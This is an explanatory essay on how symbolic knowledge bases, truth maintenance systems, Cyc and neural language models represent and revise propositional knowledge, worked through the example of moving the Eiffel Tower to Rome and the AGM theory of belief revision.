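# How symbolic systems and neural networks represent and revise propositional knowledge

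## Propositions, beliefs and the two kinds of system

Symbolic systems and neural networks are the two main kinds of program that researchers have built to hold general knowledge about the world. A symbolic system holds it as explicit sentences and applies rules to draw conclusions from them. A neural network holds it as a large collection of numbers, which a training procedure has adjusted until the network gives good outputs. Both can answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but different things inside each system correspond to that answer, so what a person could label, check or correct also differs.

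### Propositions and attitudes towards them

A *proposition* is the true-or-false content of a declarative sentence. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). Philosophers also use the word for the meanings of sentences and for whatever people believe or doubt. *Propositions* (2005), in the same encyclopedia, reports David Lewis's suspicion that no single thing can fit all these uses. Truth and falsity matter most for comparing machines, because evidence bears on them.

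A *propositional attitude* is a stance towards a proposition. One person believes that the tower is in Paris, another doubts it, and a novelist supposes that it is in Rome to see what follows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts attitudes into belief-like ones, such as suspecting and expecting, and desire-like ones, such as wishing and hoping; knowledge involves the belief-like group. The philosopher David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains why anyone studying the inside of a machine should distinguish attitudes from propositions. If the concepts "tower" and "Rome" are both active in a network, the network might be representing that the tower is in Rome or that it is not. Even after someone identifies the whole proposition, the network might be treating it as true or only supposing it.

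Philosophers call a belief stored in memory *standing* or *dispositional*, and a judgement that someone is making now *occurrent*. Most of a person's beliefs are only standing at any given moment. Chalmers, for example, believes that Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. He suggests that a neural network's standing attitudes would be in its *weights*, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed in use, and its occurrent ones in its *activations*, the numbers it computes for a particular input. The match is rough, because a language model told that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome can go on using the claim for the rest of the conversation, even though its weights have not changed.

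Belief also comes in degrees, called *credences*, which are expressed as numbers from 0 (certain that the proposition is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). In betting terms, someone with credence 0.75 that a restaurant is open should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is. A person can believe one proposition outright but not another in which she has a higher credence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman with one lottery ticket may have credence 0.9999 that it will lose and still treat the question as open, while believing outright, with a lower credence, that her son is at school.

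*Epistemic status* is the broader notion of a claim's standing as knowledge. It includes how certain the claim is and whether someone observed it, derived it, heard it from another person, assumed it for the sake of argument, disputes it or has withdrawn it. A credence cannot represent all of this. Two people may both put a coin's chance of heads at 0.7, one after 7 heads in 10 tosses and the other after 700 in 1,000. If each uses the observed frequency as the estimate, ten tails in a row will lower the first person's estimate to 0.35 (7 in 20) and the second's to about 0.69.

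*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports a test of this kind on nine language models. The experimenters led models to the same estimate in different ways, such as showing a run of outcomes, stating a rate or directly altering the activations, and then tracked how the estimate changed with new evidence. In five of the six smaller models, matching estimates diverged after the same sixteen observations, by factors of 1.6 to 2.5. The results also depended on the question asked. No evidence shifted a stated rate under one question, but under another with the same correct answer, the rate counted for as much as 54 observations. An ideal reasoner would respond only to the amount of evidence. These models' states therefore held more than a current estimate, but they did not reliably record how well supported that estimate was.

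Whether a machine can believe anything is a separate dispute, but it matters here because the rival accounts of belief fit different machines. Representationalists hold that believing a proposition requires an internal representation with that content, which must also play the right part in reasoning and decisions. A symbolic system has such a representation by design. Dispositionalists define belief by the whole pattern of actual and possible behaviour and treat the inner workings as incidental. In the encyclopedia's example, an alien settles in America as a tax lawyer and football fan, and it seems natural to credit him with beliefs about field goals whatever is going on in his head.

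*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that highly capable language models are coherent enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour well, though this was not necessarily a productive way to view early models. The paper concedes that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using "generalized" attitudes, a category broad enough to include a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. This broad sense is enough for asking how a machine represents and revises a claim.

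### The tower in Paris, and the tower in Rome

Three sentences make a small body of knowledge:

1. The Eiffel Tower is in Paris.
2. Paris is in France.
3. So the Eiffel Tower is in France.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) altered a small set of weights in a language model, GPT-J, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They named two marks of a real change in knowledge. One is *generalisation*, meaning that the model should also treat a visit to the tower as a trip to Rome. The other is *specificity*, meaning that it should not move every other tourist attraction there as well.

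The third sentence must be removed, and "the Eiffel Tower is in Italy" must be added, because Rome is in Italy. The second sentence stays. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024), which assesses whole passages that edited models write, uses the same case and adds another fact that should stay the same: the Champ de Mars, the park around the tower, is still in Paris. But "the tower stands on the Champ de Mars" is now false. Logic alone does not determine which sentences to give up, since someone could keep the third sentence and restore consistency by concluding that Rome is in France.

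### How a symbolic system works

A symbolic system has a *knowledge base*, which is the set of sentences it treats as believed, together with rules and a procedure for applying them. The example might look like this:

```
in(EiffelTower, Paris)
in(Paris, France)
if in(x, y) and in(y, z), then in(x, z)
```

The inference procedure searches for values of x, y and z that satisfy the rule's conditions. It finds EiffelTower, Paris and France, and derives in(EiffelTower, France). The procedure only matches patterns of symbols, so it can do this without any representation of what a tower is.

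If the first line is replaced with in(EiffelTower, Rome), a program that works out its answers afresh for each query will no longer derive that the tower is in France, but a program that stored that derived sentence will still have it. If in(Rome, Italy) is then added, the second program will derive that the tower is in Italy while keeping the sentence that puts it in France. It won't detect a contradiction until somebody writes a rule that nothing is in two countries at once.

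The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point by contrasting sentences with maps. Moving a mountain on a map immediately changes its distances from everything else, whereas changing one sentence changes no others until the consequences are inferred. But sentences have the advantage that they can leave details open. "There are some lakes east of the mountain" need not specify how many lakes there are or where they are, details a map can hardly avoid showing. Truth maintenance systems, programs that record which sentences support which, are one remedy for the leftover "in France".

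Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, described the whole class of such machines in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. The published version, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), defines a *physical symbol system* as one that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, expressions built from them, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression *designates* an object if the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The system must also be able to modify any expression in arbitrary ways, and an expression, once created, must persist until something explicitly changes or deletes it. This persistence makes a stored sentence easy to find and label, but it is also why the stale conclusion about France survives.

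### How a neural network works

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight. A unit computes its activation by multiplying the activation of every unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adding up the results and passing the sum through a fixed function *f*:

```
activation of unit j = f( sum over i of  weight(i→j) × activation of unit i )
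```

All the units do much the same sum, so how capable a network is depends mostly on its weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the usual training method, in which the weights start at random values. The training program gives the network an example, compares its output with the desired one, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This is called *gradient descent*. If L is the error, or *loss*, and η is a small step size, each weight w becomes w − η × ∂L/∂w, where the derivative measures how fast L would grow as w increased. *Backpropagation* is the standard way to compute these derivatives for all the weights at once.

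McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton (1986), in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, use a toy network of eight units to show how a neural network can store knowledge without writing down sentences. Four units hold a pattern for how an object looks and four hold a pattern for how it smells, with sixteen connections running from the first group to the second. One set of sixteen weights makes the visual pattern for a rose produce the pattern for its smell, and a different set does the same for a steak. Adding the two sets together, weight by weight, gives a network that gets both right, provided the two visual patterns are uncorrelated, and no connection in it is specific to the rose or the steak. On their account, the network stores connection strengths from which it can re-create a pattern, not a copy of the pattern itself.

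A *language model* is a network that takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next *token*, a token being a word or a piece of one. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a design that Meng and colleagues picture as a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer of processing. Every cell of the grid holds a list of numbers, the *hidden state* of that token at that layer. Each layer makes two additions to the state it receives:

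```
state(token i, layer l) = state(token i, layer l−1) + attention(i, l) + feed-forward(i, l)
```

The *attention* step brings in information from earlier tokens. The *feed-forward* step is a small two-layer network that works on one token's state at a time. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through all the layers, and computes its prediction from the last token's final state. If training has gone well, "Paris" gets the highest probability. GPT-2 XL, the main model in that study, has 1.5 billion weights, and today's leading models are far larger.

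In the main stage of a language model's training, the loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "Paris", the loss is 0.69 when the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 when the model gave it 0.9. This loss measures how well the model predicts text, whether or not the text is true. Training on a novel that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome therefore adjusts the same weights as training on a guidebook, and leaves no record of which text caused which adjustments.

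### From symbol systems to learned models

Newell and Simon traced the symbolic approach to Frege, Whitehead and Russell, whose formal logic turned proof into manipulating meaningless tokens by rules, and to Alan Turing's work on computing machines in the 1930s. They drew on this history for their *physical symbol system hypothesis*, which holds that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" means that any such system that is large enough can be organised to show general intelligence. They presented this as an empirical hypothesis, like the cell doctrine in biology, and said that it could be false.

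In the 1980s, *connectionism* challenged the symbolic approach by proposing that networks of simple units with learned connection strengths can model knowledge and thought. McClelland and colleagues argued that people excel at tasks where many weak constraints act at once, such as reading a smudged word or reaching past a coffee cup, and that neurons are too slow to work through the constraints one by one. They also dropped the assumption that learning means formulating explicit rules, since a network needs only connection strengths that let it act as though it knew the rules.

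Connectionists disagreed about the place of symbolic processing in cognitive science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "implementational" connectionists, who took the brain's network to be the hardware that runs a symbolic processor, from "radical" ones, who wanted to eliminate symbolic processing from the field. Critics led by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn replied that networks do not explain systematicity, the way the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think its rearrangements.

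Many scientists and philosophers once argued that neural networks would need a classical symbolic architecture added to them to reach human-level reasoning, according to *Language and Thought* (2025). Networks have since been more successful than symbolic systems in engineering, and connectionist models now form the computational basis of large language models. Even *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), whose title suggests that it sides with connectionism's critics, acknowledges this in its opening.

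Symbols may still have a role in neural networks. *Language and Thought* attributes part of these networks' success to their training on natural language, which is itself a symbolic system. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) replaced the whole process by which a network generates its internal representations with a single equation that describes a symbolic structure. The network's behaviour stayed largely the same, both in small networks that manipulate lists and in large language models working on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

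This does not establish the "necessary" half of Newell and Simon's hypothesis, though a defender could cite it as support because the symbols seem to appear "on analysis". Their definition requires not only structure but also expressions that persist and that the system can modify one at a time, and a close approximation by an equation does not show that a network has those. Every such network runs on an ordinary digital computer, which is itself close to a physical symbol system, but this does not help the defender because the symbols at that level stand for weights and activations, and none of them stands for the tower.

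### Four questions for both systems

For the purpose of comparing how the two kinds of system handle knowledge, the dispute comes down to four questions:

1. How does the system represent a proposition? In the knowledge base above, "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is one line with three parts. A network has hidden states, and someone has to find out whether any pattern in them plays the same role.
2. Where does the system store it? A line has an address. The rose and the steak shared all sixteen connections, which leaves it open whether a fact in a network of billions of weights has any location at all.
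3. How does the system mark its epistemic status? A programmer can attach "observed", "reported" or "withdrawn" to a sentence, along with a credence. The training of a language model supplies no such field, though the model may have learned something that does similar work.
4. How does the system revise it? With the tower in Rome, "in France" should go, "in Italy" should come in, and the Champ de Mars should stay where it is.

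## How a symbolic system records what it believes and why

The knowledge base in the tower example kept a stale "in France" because the program had stored that conclusion without storing what it rested on. A fuller entry might look like this:

```
sentence:       in(EiffelTower, France)
source:         derived by the program
justification:  in(EiffelTower, Paris), in(Paris, France)
context:        the world today
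certainty:      true by default
```

Few symbolic systems record a justification, source, context and certainty for every sentence. Truth maintenance systems specialise in justifications and use them to work out which other sentences to withdraw when one is withdrawn. Cyc, a hand-built knowledge base begun in 1984, also records sources and contexts, and its builders at first gave every sentence a numerical certainty.

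### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Jon Doyle published his truth maintenance system in 1979. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) sketches it as one of two parts of a reasoning program. The other part, the *problem solver*, holds the rules and draws the inferences. The truth maintenance system records each inference and uses these records to work out which sentences the program should currently believe. It treats in(EiffelTower, Paris) as a single token, so only the problem solver can match the parts of that sentence against a rule.

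Every sentence has a *node*, and a node can have any number of *justifications*. Each justification has an *in-list* and an *out-list* of other nodes. A justification is valid when every node on its in-list is labeled IN and every node on its out-list is labeled OUT. A node with at least one valid justification is IN, which means that the program believes the sentence. A node with no valid justification is OUT. A premise has a justification with both lists empty, so it is always IN.

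OUT means only that the program has no current reason to believe the sentence. If "the tower is in France" is OUT, the program need not believe that the tower is outside France. That belief would need its own node, and the two nodes would be unconnected at first because the system does not interpret the sentences. Temple University's *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* gives the usual remedy, which is to add a justification that has both sentences on its in-list and supports a contradiction node.

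The out-list makes defaults possible. To express "prices are in euros unless someone lists an exception", the programmer puts the exception on the out-list:

| Node | In-list | Out-list | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: the tower is in Paris | empty | W | IN |
| W: someone has withdrawn the Paris claim | no justification | no justification | OUT |
| Q: Paris is in France | empty | empty | IN |
| F: the tower is in France | P, Q | empty | IN |
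| X: the exceptions list includes the tower | no justification | no justification | OUT |
| E: the tower's prices are in euros | F | X | IN |

Now a user withdraws "in Paris" by entering W as a premise, and the labels change in this order:

1. W goes IN.
2. P goes OUT, because its only justification required W to be OUT.
3. F goes OUT, because P was on its in-list.
4. E goes OUT, because F was on its in-list.

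Q stays IN and X stays OUT. The system deletes nothing, so if the user takes back the withdrawal, P, F and E become IN again without any new inference.

Next the user adds "the tower is in Rome" (R), which also stands unless someone withdraws it, and the premise "Rome is in Italy" (S). The problem solver applies the rule about places inside places and records a justification for "the tower is in Italy" (I), with R and S on the in-list. It then applies the price default to Italy, which gives E a second justification, with I on the in-list and X on the out-list, and E goes back IN. The program's belief about prices is the same as at the start, but it now depends on the tower being in Italy, and the program will give that reason if a user asks for one.

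If someone later adds the tower to the exceptions list, X goes IN and E goes OUT. The new information removes a conclusion without contradicting any premise. That cannot happen in ordinary deductive logic, where whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. Reasoning that allows this is called *non-monotonic*.

Relabelling needs care because sentences can support each other in a circle. Suppose "the ticket office takes euros" justifies "the tower's prices are in euros", and vice versa. If both stayed IN after every outside reason had gone, each justification would still be valid, but nothing else would support either sentence. Doyle's system therefore requires *well-founded* support, meaning that a node's chain of reasons must never lead back to the node itself. After a change, the program suspends the labels of the nodes that the change might affect.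 It labels a node IN again only when it finds a valid justification based on nodes whose labels it has already settled.

Some circles have no consistent labelling. If a badly written rule adds the tower to the exceptions list (X) whenever its prices are in euros (E), then E makes X go IN, X makes E go OUT, and X then loses its support and goes OUT, which brings E back IN. Circles like this can keep the program running forever, and de Kleer notes that detecting them takes a lot of computation.

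### What happens when beliefs conflict

If the user adds Rome but forgets to withdraw Paris, F and I are both IN, and the program believes that the tower is in both France and Italy. If the knowledge base includes the rule against being in two countries at once, the contradiction node gets a justification with F and I on its in-list.

The contradiction node then goes IN, and the program starts *dependency-directed backtracking*. It follows the justifications backwards, from F to P and Q and from I to R and S, looking for assumptions. In Doyle's system, an assumption is a node whose current justification has a non-empty out-list. P and R are assumptions, but Q and S are premises.

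The program has to choose one of the assumptions to retract. Suppose it chooses P. To make P OUT, it has to make something on P's out-list IN, and W is the only item on that list. It therefore gives W a new justification with R on the in-list, so that the Paris claim counts as withdrawn for as long as the program believes the Rome claim. P, F and the contradiction all go OUT. If the user later withdraws the Rome claim, W loses its support, and the Paris and France claims become IN again.

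The older method, chronological backtracking, undoes the most recent choice whether or not it contributed to the problem. De Kleer compares methods on a puzzle with three two-way choices, each leading to a lengthy calculation. Trying all eight combinations separately takes 24 calculations. Chronological backtracking takes 14, but eight of those are easily avoidable, mostly because they repeat earlier work or revisit a conflict already found.

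Backtracking narrows the claims that might be false to Paris and Rome, but the justifications contain no evidence about which is more credible, so the program could equally well have rejected Rome. The AGM theory of belief revision, among others, addresses how a system should choose.

### De Kleer's alternative: keeping track of every set of assumptions

Doyle's system can represent only one state of belief at a time. A user who wants to compare the Paris and Rome stories has to switch between them, relabelling each time. De Kleer found this a serious handicap in troubleshooting electronic circuits. A troubleshooting program assumes that each component works, predicts what the circuit should do, and uses conflicts with the measurements to find the faulty part. It therefore needs to hold contradictory predictions at the same time.

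His *assumption-based* truth maintenance system replaces each proposition's single IN or OUT label with a list of the smallest sets of assumptions from which the proposition follows. In the tower example, let A be the assumption that the guidebook is right about Paris, B that a news report is right about Rome, and D that no exception applies to the prices.

| Proposition | Smallest sets of assumptions that support it |
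|---|---|
| The tower is in France | {A} |
| The tower is in Italy | {B} |
| The tower's prices are in euros | {A, D} and {B, D} |
| Paris is in France | { }, so it holds whatever anyone assumes |
| Contradiction | {A, B} |

To see what would be true if the tower were in Rome, the program starts from {B, D} and accepts every proposition with at least one supporting set contained in {B, D}. It accepts Italy and euros, but not France. Starting from {A, D} gives France and euros, and neither query changes any labels. The program adds {A, B} to a list of *nogoods*, combinations it must never use together. If an exception turns up, D becomes a nogood on its own and the euro prices lose both of their supporting sets.

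When the problem solver derives a new proposition, the system computes its label by taking one set from each premise in every possible way and merging them. In one of de Kleer's examples, x + y = 1 holds under {A, B} or {B, C, D}, while x = 1 holds under {A, C} or {D, E}. Here the letters stand for unspecified assumptions, and {A, B, E} is a nogood. Merging gives four candidates for y = 0:

```
{A, B} with {A, C}       gives  {A, B, C}       keep
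{A, B} with {D, E}       gives  {A, B, D, E}    drop: contains the nogood {A, B, E}
{B, C, D} with {A, C}    gives  {A, B, C, D}    drop: {A, B, C} is already enough
{B, C, D} with {D, E}    gives  {B, C, D, E}    keep
```

This method also handles circular support without a special check. If two propositions justify only each other, both have empty labels because neither can be derived from any set of assumptions.

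The drawback is that labels can become very large, because *n* assumptions can form 2ⁿ different sets. For example, an itinerary might depend on twenty facts, each confirmed by either of two independent guidebook entries. The user supplies only 41 justifications, two for each fact and one for the itinerary, but the itinerary's label has to list all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) ways of choosing one entry per fact.

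De Kleer argued that trouble on this scale was rare. He held that a problem that forces the system through every combination must either take exponential work to set up or have exponentially many solutions, and that his system was practical with a thousand assumptions. But Provan (1988) proved that, for almost all Boolean expressions, the work of finding every minimal set of supports grows exponentially with the number of assumptions, even where a single consistent solution takes only linear time to find. Recording every reason can therefore take far more computation than finding a consistent set of beliefs. *Focusing ATMS Problem-Solving* addresses this with an algorithm that uses a cost function to limit the search to polynomial size, even on problems with exponential labels, which necessarily leaves some supports unlisted.

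*(A)TMS in Expert Systems* (Paulokat, 1992), a collection of workshop abstracts, contrasts the large theoretical literature on these systems with the many practical problems people had when they tried to connect them to working problem solvers.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd started Cyc in 1984 to write down common sense, the knowledge that encyclopedia writers assume their readers already have. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples such as "You have to be awake to eat" and the fact that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table.

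Almost all such statements have exceptions. For example, people can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts. During heart surgery the heart is visible, and in total darkness people can see neither. Cyc therefore stores each assertion in one or more *contexts* (also called microtheories) and treats it as true there by default. Each context has its own assumptions, such as adequate light or a fictional world with vampires. When an assertion is moved to another context, any assumptions that the two contexts do not share must be included with it. The same knowledge base can then store a guidebook's claim that something is in Paris and a novel's claim that it is in Rome without conflict.

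Cyc's builders originally attached a numerical certainty to each assertion. Lenat explains that nobody knew the real probabilities, so people invented values like 0.99982, and builders of such systems tended to adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule slightly override another. Because any two numbers can be compared, each invented value also ranked its assertion against every other assertion in the system, even those written by people who had never discussed them with each other. With dozens of people doing this for hundreds of thousands of rules, the scheme became unmanageable, and the builders kept numbers only where someone had actual statistics. Elsewhere, Cyc uses explicit comparisons such as "assertion A is less likely than assertion B", which are themselves assertions in the knowledge base.

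To answer a question, Cyc assembles arguments for and against each answer and compares them. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling and combines this with rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". After about half a dozen steps it reaches a contradiction, which supports the answer that the person is smiling. The logic is sound, but the rules are only usually true, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof. The steps serve as the explanation, and Cyc can list the source of every fact and rule used in them.

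By 1995 the project had taken about 100 person-years and produced roughly a million hand-written axioms. That is 10,000 per person per year, or about 40 each working day. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus put the total at tens of millions of assertions and 2,000 person-years. If "tens of millions" means twenty million, the average rate was still about 10,000 per person per year. Total output generally fell as teams grew.

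Lenat originally expected the hand-written knowledge to reach a critical mass, and the system to start gathering more in the mid-1990s through machine learning and reading. Software sped up the work, but in 2023 people were still checking each axiom by hand before entering it.

Drawing conclusions from so many assertions was also difficult. Cyc's language can express nested statements, such as what one government wants another to believe, and no known general method reasons quickly in such a language. So the team wrote over 1,100 specialised reasoners. Cyc also had a general theorem prover as a last resort, but Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had timed out there. The team switched it off around 2013. As a result, Cyc can fail to find a conclusion that follows from what it has stored.

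One of the specialised reasoners handles chains of location, such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way, by storing all the consequences in advance. This makes answers fast, but if the tower moves, the program has to update the stored consequences as well as the tower's location. Otherwise, "in France" could again be out of date.

Opinions of Cyc now tend to be respectful about its aim and cool about its result. Stephen Wolfram, who designed the Wolfram Language but never managed to use Cyc himself, calls it "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023). Lenat's co-author Marcus, in *Doug Lenat 1950 2023*, concedes that Cyc "didn't set the world on fire" but maintains that machines still need what it was trying to provide. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025)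 describes Cyc's reception outside Lenat's company as lukewarm and suggests that this may be because the system was closed. Its being closed also limits what outsiders can check, and the figures for Cyc's size and speed come from its own developers.

In a 2026 forum thread, a member of the Permion project wrote that the project had similar aims to Cyc's but was using language models and web resources to supply the knowledge. Brickley (2026) replied by asking what had become of microtheories. The question is reasonable because text from the web rarely states the context in which each claim holds.

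### When the records are wrong

A truth maintenance system determines what to believe from its justifications and cannot check them against the world. Suppose the knowledge base also contains "the tower stands on the Champ de Mars" and "the Champ de Mars is in Paris", which together imply that the tower is in Paris. If the problem solver has recorded that inference, P has a second justification. Withdrawing the original claim will then leave P IN, and adding the claim that the tower is in Rome will produce a contradiction, which shows the user that something else has to change. If the inference has not been recorded, P goes OUT, and the knowledge base places the tower both in Rome and on the Champ de Mars in Paris without the system detecting the inconsistency.

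A wrong justification can make the system drop a belief it should keep. Someone might enter "Paris is in France" with "the tower is in Paris" on its in-list, perhaps because both came from the same page of a guidebook. If the tower's recorded location later changed, the system would stop believing that Paris is in France. The relabelling would be correct given the record, and the explanation would look as orderly as any other.

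Circular support can also come from outside the program. If one guidebook copied its entry from another, and a user enters them as two independent sources, the program has two justifications that rest on one piece of evidence. If the user withdraws one book, the claim stays IN because of the other. Neither Doyle's check for well-founded support nor de Kleer's labels can detect the copying, because it happened before the entries reached the knowledge base.

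Cyc has a tool that alerts the person entering an assertion when existing knowledge appears to contradict it. Lenat and Marcus say these alerts are usually welcome because they prompt the person to work out which context each claim belongs in. But the tool can only compare new assertions with existing ones, so it misses any error that is consistent with what Cyc already contains.

The labels have the same weakness as the sentences. The label "observed" means only that someone chose that word, and "A is less likely than B" records an opinion unless there are statistics behind it. As an example of an assertion about other assertions, Lenat gives "Most of the rules about meningitis were entered by an expert in 1975". This helps a doctor decide whether to trust the rules, since it shows how old they are and what kind of person wrote them, but it does not show whether the expert was right in 1975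 or whether the medicine has changed since.

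## How a symbolic system should revise its beliefs

The theory of *belief revision* deals with which beliefs to give up when they conflict, a choice that backtracking left open. Its dominant version is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who set it out in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors had been studying conditional sentences. AGM sets conditions that the result of a change in belief must meet and leaves programmers to work out how to compute it.

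### Adding, removing and replacing beliefs

AGM represents everything a system believes as a *belief set*, K, which contains every sentence that follows logically from its members. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of A. A belief set that contains "the tower is in Paris" therefore also contains "the tower is in Paris or in Oslo" and infinitely many other sentences. No person or program could consider them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi's answer is that a belief set contains what someone is committed to believing, whether or not she has thought of it.

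There are three operations on a belief set:

- *Expansion*, K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that p no longer follows from the rest.
- *Revision*, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

The *Levi identity* defines revision in terms of the other two. The system first gives up the opposite of the new sentence and then adds the new sentence:

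```
K * p  =  (K ÷ ¬p) + p  =  Cn((K ÷ ¬p) ∪ {p})
```

To learn that the tower is not in France, a system contracts by "the tower is in France" and then expands by "the tower is not in France". Six basic postulates say what any revision should satisfy:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K\*p = Cn(K\*p) | The result contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | p ∈ K\*p | The result contains the new sentence. |
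| Inclusion | K\*p ⊆ K + p | The result contains nothing beyond the old beliefs, the new sentence and what follows from them together. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K\*p = K + p | If the new sentence does not contradict the old beliefs, the system removes nothing. |
| Consistency | K\*p is consistent if p is | Only a self-contradictory sentence can produce contradictory beliefs. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K\*p = K\*q | The wording of the new sentence makes no difference. |

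These requirements constrain a system least when the new sentence contradicts K, which is when it most needs them. Anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so expansion produces every sentence in the language and Inclusion rules nothing out. Vacuity does not apply. A system that learned that the tower was not in France could therefore drop all its other beliefs and still satisfy the postulates.

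The belief set also cannot record the change. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) points out that AGM gives the agent no information about its own epistemic state. After the revision, "the tower is in France" is absent from K, whereas a truth maintenance system still has a node for it, labeled OUT.

### Which belief should go

Suppose that the system believes these two sentences, and treats the rule about places inside places as beyond doubt:

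1. The tower is in Paris.
2. Paris is in France.

It then learns that the tower is not in France. To stay consistent, it must give up at least one of the two sentences, but either one would do. It could conclude that the tower is not in Paris or that Paris is not in France.

Gärdenfors proposed that a system should rank its beliefs by *epistemic entrenchment*, which is how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and give up the least entrenched first. He thought that laws of nature, for example, should generally outlast single facts because they explain more. In the tower example, a system could reasonably rank "Paris is in France" above "the tower is in Paris", since many other beliefs about addresses, laws and train journeys depend on the first.

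The formal rule is slightly indirect. When a system contracts by p, it keeps a belief q only if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. The purpose of the "or" is to test how well q would hold up if p turned out to be false. In this example p is "the tower is in France", and the numbers below show only the order of the beliefs:

| Belief | Rank |
|---|---|
| The tower is in France | 1 |
| The tower is in France, or the tower is in Paris | 1 |
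| The tower is in France, or Paris is in France | 2 |

The second line ranks no higher than the first, so the system gives up "the tower is in Paris". The third line ranks higher than the first, so the system keeps "Paris is in France". After the system adds that the tower is not in France, it can infer that the tower is not in Paris. It still can't infer whether the tower is in Rome.

If the ranks of the last two lines are swapped, the same procedure keeps the belief that the tower is in Paris and gives up the belief that Paris is in France. This result also satisfies every postulate. If all the system's beliefs that could be false have the same rank, the procedure discards everything except the new sentence.

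Gärdenfors and Makinson later proved that any operation satisfying the six postulates, plus two more about conjunctions, behaves as though it were following an ordering of this kind. They also proved that every such ordering produces an operation that satisfies all eight, and Adam Grove proved both results in a different form. The ordering therefore settles the choices that logic leaves open. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of how programmers might implement the theory, lists AGM's limited guidance on acquiring these preferences from users, data or experts among the main obstacles. Cyc's statements that one assertion is less likely than another could supply part of an ordering.

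Success, the most disputed of the six postulates, requires the system to accept any new sentence, even a hoax about the tower. Two alternatives drop this requirement. *Credibility-limited revision* revises by a new sentence only if it belongs to a given set of credible sentences, and otherwise leaves the beliefs unchanged. *Semi-revision* adds the new sentence first, then restores consistency by giving up either that sentence or some of the old beliefs. Both need judgements from outside the logic about what is credible or which belief is worth more. AGM is still the reference point for such proposals, and *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) calls it the "gold standard" of the field.

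### Taking a belief back

Contraction has its own postulates, and the most debated is *Recovery*. It requires that if a system gives up p and then adds it again, all its original beliefs come back:

```
K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p
```

Under the recovery principle, a system that gives up a belief and then regains it should get back all its original beliefs, so that it loses as little as possible. This seems right for someone who stops believing she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds it. But the encyclopedia gives a counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. When a friend tells her that the book is a novel, she stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. Later a reliable source says that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery would make her believe in the son and the daughter again, although her only evidence for them was the novel.

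The beliefs that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter return because the belief set includes everything its members imply. It contains "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" because "she had a son" implies it. This conditional doesn't support the claim that she had a child, so contraction leaves it in place. When the claim that she had a child is restored, the two together imply that she had a son. The dispute over Recovery is about giving up a claim and later restoring it, and doesn't affect revision by the Levi identity. When a system revises by "the tower is not in France", the conditionals that Recovery requires it to keep all begin "if the tower is in France", and the new sentence implies them all.

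According to the encyclopedia, finding a plausible contraction for belief sets without Recovery is still an open problem. Under the best-known alternative, *severe withdrawal*, for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, at least one can't be given up without losing the other. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, either giving up the belief about her car makes her lose the one about Shakespeare, or giving up the belief about Shakespeare makes her lose the one about her car.

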